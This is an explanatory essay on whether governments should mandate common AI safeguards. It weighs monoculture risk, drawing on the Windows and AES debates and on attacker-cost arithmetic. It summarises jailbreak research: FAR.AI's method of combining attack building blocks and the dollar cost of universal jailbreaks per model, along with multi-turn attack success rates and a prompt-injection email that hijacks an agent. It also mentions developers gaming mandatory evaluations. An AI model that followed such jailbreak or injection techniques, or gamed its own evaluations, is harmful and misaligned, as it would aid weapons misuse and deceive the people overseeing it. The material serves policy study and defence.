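# Mandatory AI safeguards and the adversaries who specialize against them

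## What it means to make a safeguard mandatory

An AI safeguard, or control, is any technical measure meant to stop an AI system from causing harm or helping someone else cause it. Companies that run large AI models already use many by choice. They train models to refuse certain requests, filter what users send and what models answer, test new models before release, and watch accounts for signs of abuse. A safeguard becomes mandatory when a government requires every developer, or every developer above a certain size, to use it. Supporters of such rules mostly worry about companies that would otherwise do too little. Some critics worry that if all developers share the same protection, every attacker has reason to study it, and a single flaw would leave all their systems vulnerable. Security specialists call this a monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop.

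Suppose a regulator orders twenty AI services to install the same safety classifier, a smaller AI model that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. Before the order, each service had its own safeguards, some good and some poor, and a few had none. An attacker who spent a month defeating one service's filter gained access to that service and perhaps little else, and an attacker who needed only one service would have looked for a careless one and avoided the work. After the order, no careless service remains among the twenty, but a month of work on the shared classifier may open all of them. Whether the order helped depends on how much better the classifier is than what it replaced, and on whether the attacker needs one service or many.

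### What a rule might require

A classifier checks requests or answers at the moment of use. When someone asks how to make a nerve agent, it scores the request or the draft answer, and the service refuses if the score is above some threshold. This stops single exchanges that look dangerous, but it is much less effective against a task split into harmless-looking pieces. A stricter threshold also produces more false refusals, in which the classifier blocks harmless requests. Attackers use jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests, so it is the most serious threat when twenty services run the same classifier.

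An evaluation takes place before release. Testers measure, for instance, whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, or how often skilled attempts at misuse succeed. The results can stop a developer from releasing the model, or from releasing it without further protection, but an evaluation doesn't block individual requests. The developer often has the most to gain from beating a mandatory evaluation, and may tune a model to the test or keep it just under a threshold.

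Monitoring covers activity over time, across many requests and accounts or across the steps of an AI agent, a system that takes actions such as sending email or running code. It can catch a harmful task split into pieces, or detect a thousand accounts trying the same odd phrase. It often catches misuse late, so it mainly prevents repetition. The operator can suspend the account, halt the agent, or report the trick to whoever maintains the classifier. Monitors are probably also harder for attackers to study, because a classifier responds within seconds, while the only sign of a monitor may be an account closed days later.

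A rule can require any of these in two ways. A mechanism mandate specifies the safeguard or test that everyone must use, such as "every service shall run version 3 of the national weapons classifier on all requests." A performance mandate specifies the result and lets each firm choose the method, such as "an independent team with 200 hours of access must fail to extract working weapons instructions." Both examples are invented, and real rules tend to fall between them. A performance mandate still needs a way to measure the result, and if every firm faces the same measurement, firms may well converge on whatever passes it.

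### What attackers do, and what they want

Attackers can respond to a new safeguard by specialization, concentrating on defeating that safeguard, or by displacement, moving to a less protected target. These responses call for opposite remedies. If fifteen of the twenty services install the classifier and attackers move to the other five, the obvious remedy is to cover those five too. If all twenty have it and attackers concentrate on breaking it, wider coverage only increases what they gain by succeeding.

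Who the attackers are matters at least as much. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, separates malicious customers, who try to get forbidden output such as help with a biological weapon, from malicious outside data, such as an email written so that an AI agent asked only to summarize it sends the user's messages to a stranger. The customer is usually an any-one attacker, who needs only one vulnerable system, while the writer of the email is usually a many-target attacker, who gains more with each system broken. There are exceptions, since a customer who sells jailbreaks to others profits from every service they work on, but the distinction shows why variety among safeguards can help malicious customers and hinder people who write malicious emails.

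Some invented numbers make the point. Say that a month's work beats any given classifier with probability 0.1.

- With one classifier on all twenty services, a month's work has a 10% chance of opening everything. The expected haul is 20 × 0.1 = 2 services.
- With twenty unrelated classifiers of equal quality, a month spent on one of them has a 10% chance of opening one service. The expected haul is 0.1.

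Variety cuts the many-target attacker's return by a factor of twenty but leaves the any-one attacker's chance of success at 10%. If attempts take so little effort that the any-one attacker can properly try all twenty classifiers within the month, the chance of breaking at least one rises to 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Uneven quality also helps this attacker. If one service has a filter that fails half the time, the attacker can target that service and ignore the other nineteen.

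Specialization adds months of work against the same classifier. If ten people each spend a month on the common classifier and share what they find, the chance that at least one of them breaks it rises from 10% to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If one succeeds, all ten can get past the safeguard on all twenty services. These figures assume that attempts succeed or fail independently. If an attack on one classifier usually transfers, meaning that it also succeeds against the others, twenty different classifiers are more like one, and variety adds much less protection.

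Each service can also use a variety of safeguards. If a request has a 10% chance of passing each of two unrelated classifiers, it has a 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, chance of passing both, which hinders both kinds of attacker. But if all twenty services run the same pair, the pair is again a common target.

A mandate on the twenty services does not cover open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up the model) anyone can download and run. Rescorla thinks this makes it impractical to prevent misuse by sophisticated users, because open models are already powerful enough for many purposes. This displacement beyond the regulator's reach is an option mainly for the any-one attacker. The fraudster with the malicious email cannot switch to an open model at home, because the fraud needs the victims' agents, wherever those run.

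### The law in December 2026

None of the main laws on advanced AI in force or enacted by early December 2026 requires developers to run a particular classifier, evaluation or monitor, though some come closer than others.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026 (law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it approaches ten matters, including setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applying mitigations, using third parties to check those mitigations, and securing model weights against theft (State of California, *California SB 53*, 2025). The statute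 does not specify which mitigations to use. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement as companies designing their own risk practices and disclosing the evidence, while public bodies check the claims.

New York and Illinois have copied most of this. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, has the same ten headings but requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles them. Its transparency and reporting duties name no technical safeguard either. The *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's statute page. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. The audit covers the company's internal controls and its compliance with the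 framework and transparency duties, but the act prescribes no common technical test. The audit and framework duties do not start until January 1, 2028.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says three states share a "core regulatory template". It is a template for documents, and two companies can fill it in with entirely different defenses. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can track.

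Still, a company that writes a particular classifier into its framework must then run it. In New York, failure to follow one's own framework can cost up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. The company may change the framework first and publish its reasons within 30 days, so the duty need not delay a repair. Publication could also show attackers which safeguards they face, but all three statutes let companies redact details to protect cybersecurity or public safety. The first of the ten headings covers how the company incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If the industry ever agrees on one classifier, these laws would push companies toward it even though no legislator had named it.

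The European Union has gone further on a narrower subject. Its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act to ban AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Companies had until December 2, 2026 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The ban covers any system built to produce such material. It also covers a general system if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", achievable without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

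This is close to a pure performance mandate. Recital 12, part of the explanatory preamble, lists measures a provider could use, including data cleaning, refusal training, content classifiers, filters and abuse detection, but requires none of them. It treats safeguards as adequate if they align with the state of the art *and* demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, taking into account foreseeable attempts at circumvention. The second condition concerns results, but the first compares a provider with its peers, and a cautious legal department will read it as a reason to buy the same safeguards those peers have bought.

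That pull is stronger elsewhere in EU law. For AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, the regulation requires the European Commission to request standards that carry a "presumption of conformity", which means that a company that follows the standard counts as compliant unless someone shows otherwise. Companies don't have to use the standard, but it is usually the easiest way to be confident that they comply. The duty to mark AI-generated content comes closest to naming a kind of technical measure. PubAffairs Bruxelles describes it as a watermarking obligation, also applying from December 2. A watermark is a signal in the content that allows others to detect and trace it. The details are left first to voluntary codes of practice. If the Commission finds a code inadequate, it may set common rules itself, and those could amount to a mechanism mandate.

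The main US federal text is Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It orders agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. Developers may volunteer to have their models assessed, and to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. This creates a common but voluntary test, which measures what a model can do rather than whether its safeguards hold. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance.

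Practice has moved away from that text. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over a reported way around its safeguards (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). By December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described approval before release as in effect the administration's current approach. It also reported that a White House body, the SI Force, had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

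### Bills that would create a common test

Several bills before Congress would make testing compulsory. Hashim and colleagues compare the first three below; Mills describes the fourth.

| Bill | Who would test | What would hang on it |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government-set safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block release |
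| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | A model needs approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | The government could block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency | A mandatory review, before release, of a model's use for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological or radiological weapons |

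Other proposals are less definite about testing. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) covers a set of principles, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a draft that combines a duty of care with a power to block releases. A bill from Representative Ted Lieu comes closest to naming a mechanism. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. A kill switch doesn't filter requests, so a jailbreaker has no reason to study it, but someone who wanted to knock AI services offline might.

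Among the four testing bills, the risk of creating a single target depends on who writes the test. Government evaluators using one set of standards, as under SAFE, would probably give every developer much the same test. Independent verification organizations could each design their own, which would make the tests harder to study for and the results harder to compare, unless the new regulator in the Commerce Department told them all what to measure. Apart from the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model, most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months, leaving time to settle such details.

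## The case for one common minimum

Some attackers, such as someone who wants help with a weapon, need to break only one AI model, and they can choose whichever available model costs the least to break. If a company doubles the cost of breaking the best-protected model, these attackers still pay the same amount. If a rule instead requires every model to cost at least a set amount to break, they pay at least that amount whichever model they choose. This is the main argument for a common minimum. It would be weak if the big developers all protected their models about equally well, but in July 2026 the nonprofit research group FAR.AI published evidence that they do not.

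### FAR.AI's leaderboard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The team assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. One block gives the model an invented persona, another claims official authority, and another presents a fictional technical manual with a chapter left for the model to complete. Few blocks work alone, according to an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave (The Cognitive Revolution, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*), so the team combined them. A program generated 1,000 random combinations, and one experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their flaws) designed another 500 by hand.

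Each combination was then tested on harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The first screen used eight requests per domain. Combinations that worked on at least half of them went on to 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half were tested on the full set of 72. A combination that worked on at least three quarters of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. The first screen alone took 1,500 × 40 × 4 = 240,000 prompts, and FAR.AI puts the total at several hundred thousand.

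Conditions were nearly identical for all four models. The main difference was that the team screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning setting and the other two at a high one. Less reasoning generally makes a model easier to break, so this should have put Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage, yet they did best.

Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 500 hand-designed attacks, 385 were universal in at least one domain on Grok and 231 on Gemini. Neither method found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

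FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives $58 as the cost of an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested", with $24 for cyber alone, and reports no universal jailbreak below about $14,000 for the two strongest models. In the technical report, however, the $58 is an average, calculated by dividing the money spent on Grok by the number of jailbreaks found that were universal in at least one domain. Random search found no universal jailbreaks for Grok in biology. The technical report also estimates the cost of finding one reusable jailbreak and confirming that it works, which is closer to what an attacker would actually pay.

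| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

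The $14,200 is a statistical lower bound. In cells where its search found no universal jailbreak, FAR.AI is 95% confident that an attacker using its method would have to spend at least that much to find one, if one exists. Because the bound is the same in all of these cells, it doesn't show whether Claude or GPT is harder to break. All the figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.

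### Who has to improve

In the chemical row, the attacker pays $102 to break Grok. That price would stay the same if Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 ten times harder to break, or if Google alone fixed Gemini. If SpaceXAI alone fixed Grok, the attacker would switch to Gemini and pay $307. The price passes $14,200, about 140 times the original, only when Google and SpaceXAI both reach the level of the other two companies.

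Nearly all of the benefit therefore comes when the last company complies. This makes voluntary improvement a weak approach, since each lagging company can correctly say that fixing its own safeguards would change little while another company still lags. Companies also disagree about what is urgent. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that one developer had answered a report of a serious universal jailbreak with "that's not on our roadmap", while another treated the same kind of finding as a top priority.

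The results in biology hint at what a shared expectation can do. Biology is the only domain where all four models held up against random search, and Gleave thinks this is partly because every company started there and voluntary commitments concentrated on it. The hand-designed attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 but none on its successor, Grok 4.5, which was no better in the other four domains. Gleave also thinks the line between harmful and harmless questions is clearer in biology than in chemistry, so the commitments may not fully explain the results.

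The biology result is also less certain than it looks. Human reviewers found that the automated scoring had missed a third of the real jailbreaks in biology, compared with 11% in cyber. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on all 72 requests would score about 67% and fail the 75% test. The misses can't be that evenly spread, because the same scoring counted the ten on Grok 4.3, but it may well have missed some other universal jailbreaks in biology.

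### How much protection a higher price buys

Many attackers don't need a universal jailbreak. A person planning one attack needs only one set of answers, and patience may be enough to get it. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that all four gave usable plans in under 12 hours each, two for a bomb and two for an attack on the electrical grid. The tests predate the releases that FAR.AI ranked highest, but they suggest that for a single plan the gap between the best and worst models was much smaller than a hundredfold.

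$14,200 is also not much money for an organized group. Gleave says a determined expert can break OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards in weeks. He also cites Cambridge researchers who found that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its cells to jailbreak the models it uses for work on explosives. A common minimum at the level of today's best models would probably stop people with little skill or time. It would slow a well-funded group but might not stop it.

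Later measurements still show a spread. In August 2026 the security company F5 ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last, according to its *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (2026). OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which the AI testing company Gray Swan includes in its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In November, single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. In a public contest that month, the break rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 9 tries on average to break the weakest model and more than 300 to break the strongest. These rates count single breaks rather than universal jailbreaks, so they can't show whether the gap FAR.AI reported has narrowed.

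### What the Minimal Standard requires

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, which sets out common jailbreak techniques and ways of combining them. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered attack of these kinds can reliably extract usable help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons.

This prescribes resistance to attacks, so a law that adopted it would be much closer to a performance mandate than to a mechanism mandate. Timm and colleagues do recommend particular defenses, but separately, as advice on reaching the bar cheaply:

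- monitoring the model's reasoning before it answers
- monitoring signals inside the model while it writes
- filtering requests and answers with independent classifiers
- training the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's

A company could meet the minimum with safeguards other than those listed. Many would probably copy the list, and how much that matters depends on how similar the copies are.

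FAR.AI based its minimum standard on what companies could achieve with publicly described defenses that other developers already use in their products. A company that fails can't claim that the problem is unsolved, because its competitors have solved that much of it. Using existing defenses also makes the standard quick to adopt. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI services, or use it to decide which models most need testing. However, a standard based on existing defenses will lag behind the newest attacks.

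FAR.AI also left out a class of stronger attacks. Its tests used only static attacks, which send prepared text regardless of how the model responds. Dynamic attacks adjust after each refusal and try again. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that dynamic attacks can work best against the most robust models, but they postponed testing them because each requires its own search against a live model. That is practical for a handful of requests but not for thousands of combinations. They also removed details of the successful jailbreaks from the public report to avoid helping attackers. Governments, developers and established security researchers can ask for the full version.

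Leaving out dynamic attacks matters a good deal. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, a comparison of 15 models, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 2% of the time in a single message and 11% over several turns. For GPT-5.4 the rate rose from 3% to 25%. For some models it fell, so a ranking based on prepared attacks might not hold for an attacker who adapts. In the same comparison, the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast was 45 percentage points lower with reasoning mode on, which suggests that at least some weak deployments could improve without new research.

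A legal minimum would need two things that Version 1.0 lacks. The first is a limit on false refusals. FAR.AI's ranking counts successful attacks, so a model that refused every question about chemistry would score perfectly on chemical weapons. Gleave describes asking Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented and being moved to a less capable model because the question looked biological. A newer comparison, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), scores models both on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones, and a regulator would be wise to do the same.

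The other is a rule for raising the minimum as models become more capable. FAR.AI promises revisions but gives no schedule tied to capability. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report published by the research institute GovAI, finds no agreement on how safeguards should strengthen as models do, or even on how to judge whether safeguards work.

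### Shared scrutiny and the example of AES

A second argument for a common minimum is that when everyone relies on one design, defenders can all work on finding and fixing its flaws. The usual example is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the cipher that protects much of the world's stored data and internet traffic.

In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology invited cryptographers anywhere to propose a replacement for DES, an older encryption standard whose keys had become short enough for computers to guess. It accepted fifteen designs, published them and asked the public to try to break them. The competing teams had good reason to attack each other's work, and rivals found a weakness in one entry, Magenta, at the conference where its designers presented it. The institute cut the field to five in 1999 and in 2000 chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan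 Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. After another decade of study, an attack published in 2011 still needed about 2¹²⁶ operations against the version with 128-bit keys, hardly better than trying all 2¹²⁸ keys. If fifteen companies had each used a different cipher, each cipher would have received much less scrutiny.

Scrutiny seems to help AI safeguards too. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results on their leaderboard to more than a year of attack and repair, starting with the layered defenses that Anthropic and OpenAI introduced in May and July 2025. Gleave spent most of a decade convinced that defenders would lose this contest. He now thinks they have the advantage when the attacker wants long, detailed help, because the attacker has to keep the model answering for thousands of words without triggering any monitor. But Anthropic and OpenAI improved their defenses separately, so their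 success supports intense scrutiny without showing that they needed to share a design.

The analogy is weakest on what makes a cipher strong. Nobody has proved that AES is unbreakable, but the defender has an enormous margin because each extra bit of key doubles the work of guessing it and adds almost no work to encrypting. A classifier has no comparable margin. It learns from examples where to draw the line between harmful and harmless text and will always misclassify some cases, and an attacker can keep rewording a request until one version gets through.

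AES also gives each user a secret key. If one person's key leaks, that person can change it without affecting anyone else. If a jailbreak for a shared classifier leaks, anyone can use it until the maintainer repairs the classifier, and the repaired classifier is a new design that needs testing again. Cryptographers could publish all of AES because its security depends only on the key, but attackers with a full copy of a classifier could search it for errors on their own computers, where nobody would see the attempts.

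The competition is the part of the AES story that applies best to AI safeguards. Regulators could reward people for breaking safeguards and turn each successful attack into a test for every developer, whatever defenses each one uses. Gray Swan already runs public contests of this sort and has paid more than $1 million in prizes. Timm and colleagues likewise recommend turning each newly found jailbreak into a reusable template for later tests.

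### Models outside any minimum

The most awkward objection to the weakest-link argument follows from its own premise. If attackers need only the model that is easiest to break, and an open-weight model takes almost no effort to break, then a minimum for hosted models seems to achieve nothing. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) reported that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading open-weight model, 98 to 100% of the time in every domain tested. One public jailbreak written for its predecessor worked unchanged. FAR.AI used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft harmful requests for the leaderboard and to produce the sample answers used in its scoring. According to Gleave, FAR.AI has tested every frontier open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. He accepts that if all American developers adopted the best safeguards,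 the remaining misuse would move to open models, most of which come from China.

The best reply is that the attacker needs a model capable of the task. They will look for the one that is easiest to misuse among those that are good enough, and for the hardest tasks those may all be hosted by companies that a regulator can reach. A minimum would then guard against misuse of capabilities that the best hosted models have and open models don't yet. This protection lasts only until an open model catches up, and F5 finds the gap in capability narrowing while the gap in security stays about the same. For tasks that open models can already do well, a minimum on hosted services does very little against this kind of attacker. It could still help against people who hijack other users' AI agents, but FAR.AI's tests did not cover agents.

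Regulators could also try to set a minimum for open models, though it would have to differ from the one for hosted models. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (Duan, Kara and colleagues, 2026) groups current practices by where they operate. Monitoring and access control depend on a company hosting the model, so they stop working once anyone can download it. Refusal training stays in the weights, but people who have the weights can train it away. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data looks more durable, because it aims to keep the model from learning that material. OpenAI did this for its open-weight model gpt-oss. Gleave says the practice hasn't become standard because companies are reluctant to interfere with the most expensive stage of training. Filtering may also suit biology better than cyber, where the dangerous skills overlap heavily with ordinary programming.

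Holding Chinese developers to the same minimum would take some form of international agreement. Gleave thinks common safety standards are plausible if countries make them a condition of access to each other's markets. Such an agreement could cover only future releases, since nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

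## The case that one required safeguard gives every attacker the same target

A common minimum standard removes the careless services that attackers would otherwise choose, but if every service meets it with the same safeguard, attackers face the same target everywhere. Security specialists debated this danger long before anyone proposed rules for AI, most famously over Microsoft Windows.

### The 2003 report on Windows

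In September 2003, Dan Geer and six other security specialists warned that the same attack could compromise nearly all personal computers. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) cited one estimate that Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, and another that put its market share above 97%.

They held that only two kinds of attack threaten a whole society. The first is an attack on a unique and indispensable system, such as air traffic control, which a government can protect by spending enough on it. The second is a cascade, in which each captured computer attacks others. The Nimda and Slammer worms spread quickly because they "did not have to guess much about the target computers". Spare computers protect against random breakdowns but not against a cascade, because they have the same flaw, so only a mixture of different systems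 limits the damage.

Geer and colleagues based their case on Windows's complexity as well as its uniformity. They estimated that Microsoft's operating systems had four to six times as much code as competing ones. Using the rule of thumb that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code, they concluded that Windows probably had 15 to 35 times as many flaws. Repairs also reached users slowly. Microsoft was issuing a mandatory patch about every six days, and the Slammer worm exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier. An AI safeguard that every service must run would be as uniform as Windows, but it could be much simpler, and twenty companies can install an update faster than millions of households.

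The report's main remedy was to limit any one operating system to 50% of the computers in a government or a critical industry. Geer and colleagues also wanted Microsoft to publish the specifications of its interfaces and offer Office on other platforms, so that customers could switch to other systems. They saw little use in splitting Microsoft into an operating system company and an applications company, since that would create two monopolies.

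The report's reception depended a good deal on who published it. The Computer and Communications Industry Association was an old opponent of Microsoft, and Ward (2003), in *Microsoft Monopoly Puts Computing at Risk*, called the introduction a "broadside". The seven told reporters that the association had not influenced them, and one of them, Perry Metzger, said that a world running only Apple's Mac OS X would have the same problem. Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the security company @Stake, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*. That article, published three years later, found that little had changed because standardizing still made economic sense.

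The Register, a technology news site, raised a better objection, which Udell endorsed in *Monoculture on the Potomac*. A monoculture with a sound basic design might be safe, because it would have few flaws for its popularity to magnify. This is possible in principle but hard to count on for a safety classifier, which will always misjudge some requests.

### Aucsmith's reply and the Air Force desktop

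Later in 2003 Geer debated the report with Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft in *Monoculture*, an exchange in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy*. Aucsmith replied that diversity has a cost. Companies standardize to save on buying, running and maintaining computers, and a company that writes its own applications would have to rewrite them for each platform. Airlines also standardize their aircraft, accepting the risk that a design defect could ground a whole type.

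The airline comparison is incomplete because an airline that standardizes bears most of the loss if its fleet is grounded, while someone who buys popular software also makes that software a better target for attacks on everyone else. The technology policy blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) described this as an externality, a harm that the buyer has no incentive to avoid, but noted that the convenience of shared software might still outweigh the extra risk.

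Aucsmith's comparison of computers to living things matters more for AI. Living things differ in their defenses but share much of their basic chemistry, and he thought computers were similar, with varied antivirus software and firewalls behind standardized interfaces. A safety classifier is a defense, like antivirus software, so someone who accepted all of Aucsmith's reasoning could still oppose requiring a single classifier while favoring common formats for testing safeguards and reporting attacks.

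The closest precedent for a required safeguard is the US Air Force's requirement that all new desktop computers run virtually the same operating system and applications. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, held a workshop on the plan in October 2007. Their report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), found that the effect of this uniformity on security depends on the kind of attack.

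| Attack | What it exploits | Effect of identical systems |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Mistakes in how someone set up a system | Helps, because experts can set up one configuration carefully |
| Technology | Errors in the software itself | Hurts, because one error exposes every system |
| Trust | Systems that trust other systems on the same network | Helps, because a varied network offers more ways in |

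Birman and Schneider advised the Air Force to go ahead. They believed that configuration attacks were the most common, though the workshop had no data to confirm this, and they expected attackers to turn to technology attacks once the easy mistakes were gone. They also warned that any successful standard is a monoculture, because attackers have good reason to study whatever becomes widespread. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009), they concluded that a common platform is sensible if software automatically varies the individual copies. Geer later granted in ACM Queue that identical computers and varied ones each have advantages.

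All three kinds of attack have counterparts in AI. A service that filters requests but not answers has a configuration mistake, which a clear rule would correct. The weak results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in FAR.AI's tests look at least partly like configuration mistakes, since two competitors were already selling models that resisted the same tricks. A universal jailbreak of a shared classifier is a technology attack. In a trust attack, an attacker would hijack one AI agent and use it to send malicious instructions to other agents that trust it. A mandate would therefore probably help at first, while carelessness is still common. After that, much depends on whether the shared design is worth the effort of breaking.

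### The attacker's sum

Breaking a safeguard is profitable when the attacker's gain from each service, multiplied by the number of services that use the safeguard, is greater than the cost of breaking it.

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) applies the same calculation to ordinary software to explain why criminals mostly ignore programs with few users. A program with 10 million users has a thousand times as many users as one with 10,000, but costs far less than a thousand times as much to break. Attackers also behave as if F were large. In *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (2015), Allodi and Massacci studied records of attacks on more than a million real systems. They found that the great majority of attacks on any given software version used only one vulnerability, and that attackers kept an exploit for about two years before replacing it.

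Now suppose that the N services are divided equally among k different designs. Breaking one design opens N/k services. If the same attack also works on each of the other k − 1 designs with probability t, the transfer rate, it opens 1 + (k − 1)t designs on average. The expected yield is

(N/k) × (1 + (k − 1)t) × g

This is N × g divided by k if no attack transfers, but N × g if every attack does, which is the same as with no variety.

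Here is an example with invented numbers. Twenty services are each worth $50,000 to the attacker, and a design costs $600,000 to break.

- One shared design yields 20 × $50,000 = $1,000,000, so the attack pays.
- Two designs with no transfer yield $500,000, so it doesn't.
- Two designs with transfer yield $500,000 × (1 + t), which exceeds $600,000 once t is above 0.2.

The 50% limit that Geer and colleagues proposed would require at least two designs, so in this example it would work only if fewer than one attack in five transferred. Each additional design helps, but less than the one before.

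| Number of designs | Yield with no transfer | Transfer rate above which the attack pays |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $500,000 | 0.20 |
| 4 | $250,000 | 0.47 |
| 10 | $100,000 | 0.56 |
| 20 | $50,000 | 0.58 |

As the number of designs grows, the yield approaches N × t × g, so the threshold in the last column never exceeds $600,000 ÷ $1,000,000, or 0.6. If more than 60% of attacks transfer, no amount of variety makes this attack unprofitable. The case for variety therefore depends on measured transfer rates.

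So far F has stayed the same, but shared scrutiny of the kind that AES received may raise it, and services with the same classifier can warn one another of attacks. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed a similar system for ordinary software, in which copies of the same program watch for attacks and notify one another. If pooled defense raises F to $1,200,000 and the shared design still yields $1,000,000, the attack loses money.

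In that example, doubling the cost of the attack exactly offsets doubling the prize. The attacker gets back 83 cents per dollar whether they break one shared design for $1,200,000 or either of two separate designs for $600,000 each. If any attacks transfer between the separate designs, the shared one is the worse investment for the attacker. More generally, sharing deters better than k separate designs if it multiplies F by more than k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)t). With four designs, F must rise by more than a factor of 4 if no attacks transfer, but only 1.6 if half of them do.

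Nobody knows how much pooling would raise F for an AI safeguard. In a message to the Bugtraq security mailing list, Crispin Cowan (2003) estimated that two different systems take an attacker about twice the effort to defeat and a defender about twice the effort to deploy. A defender who can't double the budget has to spend less on each design, which may make each one easier to break.

Variety makes a difference only within a certain range of costs. In the example, if attacks don't transfer between designs, the attack is profitable with either one design or two when F is below $500,000, and unprofitable with either when F is above $1,000,000. If F is below $50,000, a single service repays the attack, so even twenty unrelated designs would not deter it. Costs that low may be realistic. FAR.AI's lower bound of about $14,200 for the strongest models doesn't rule them out, though its tests did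 not cover hijacking agents.

The sum describes many-target attackers. For an any-one attacker N drops out, and only the cost of breaking the cheapest design counts.

### When attackers turned to Macs

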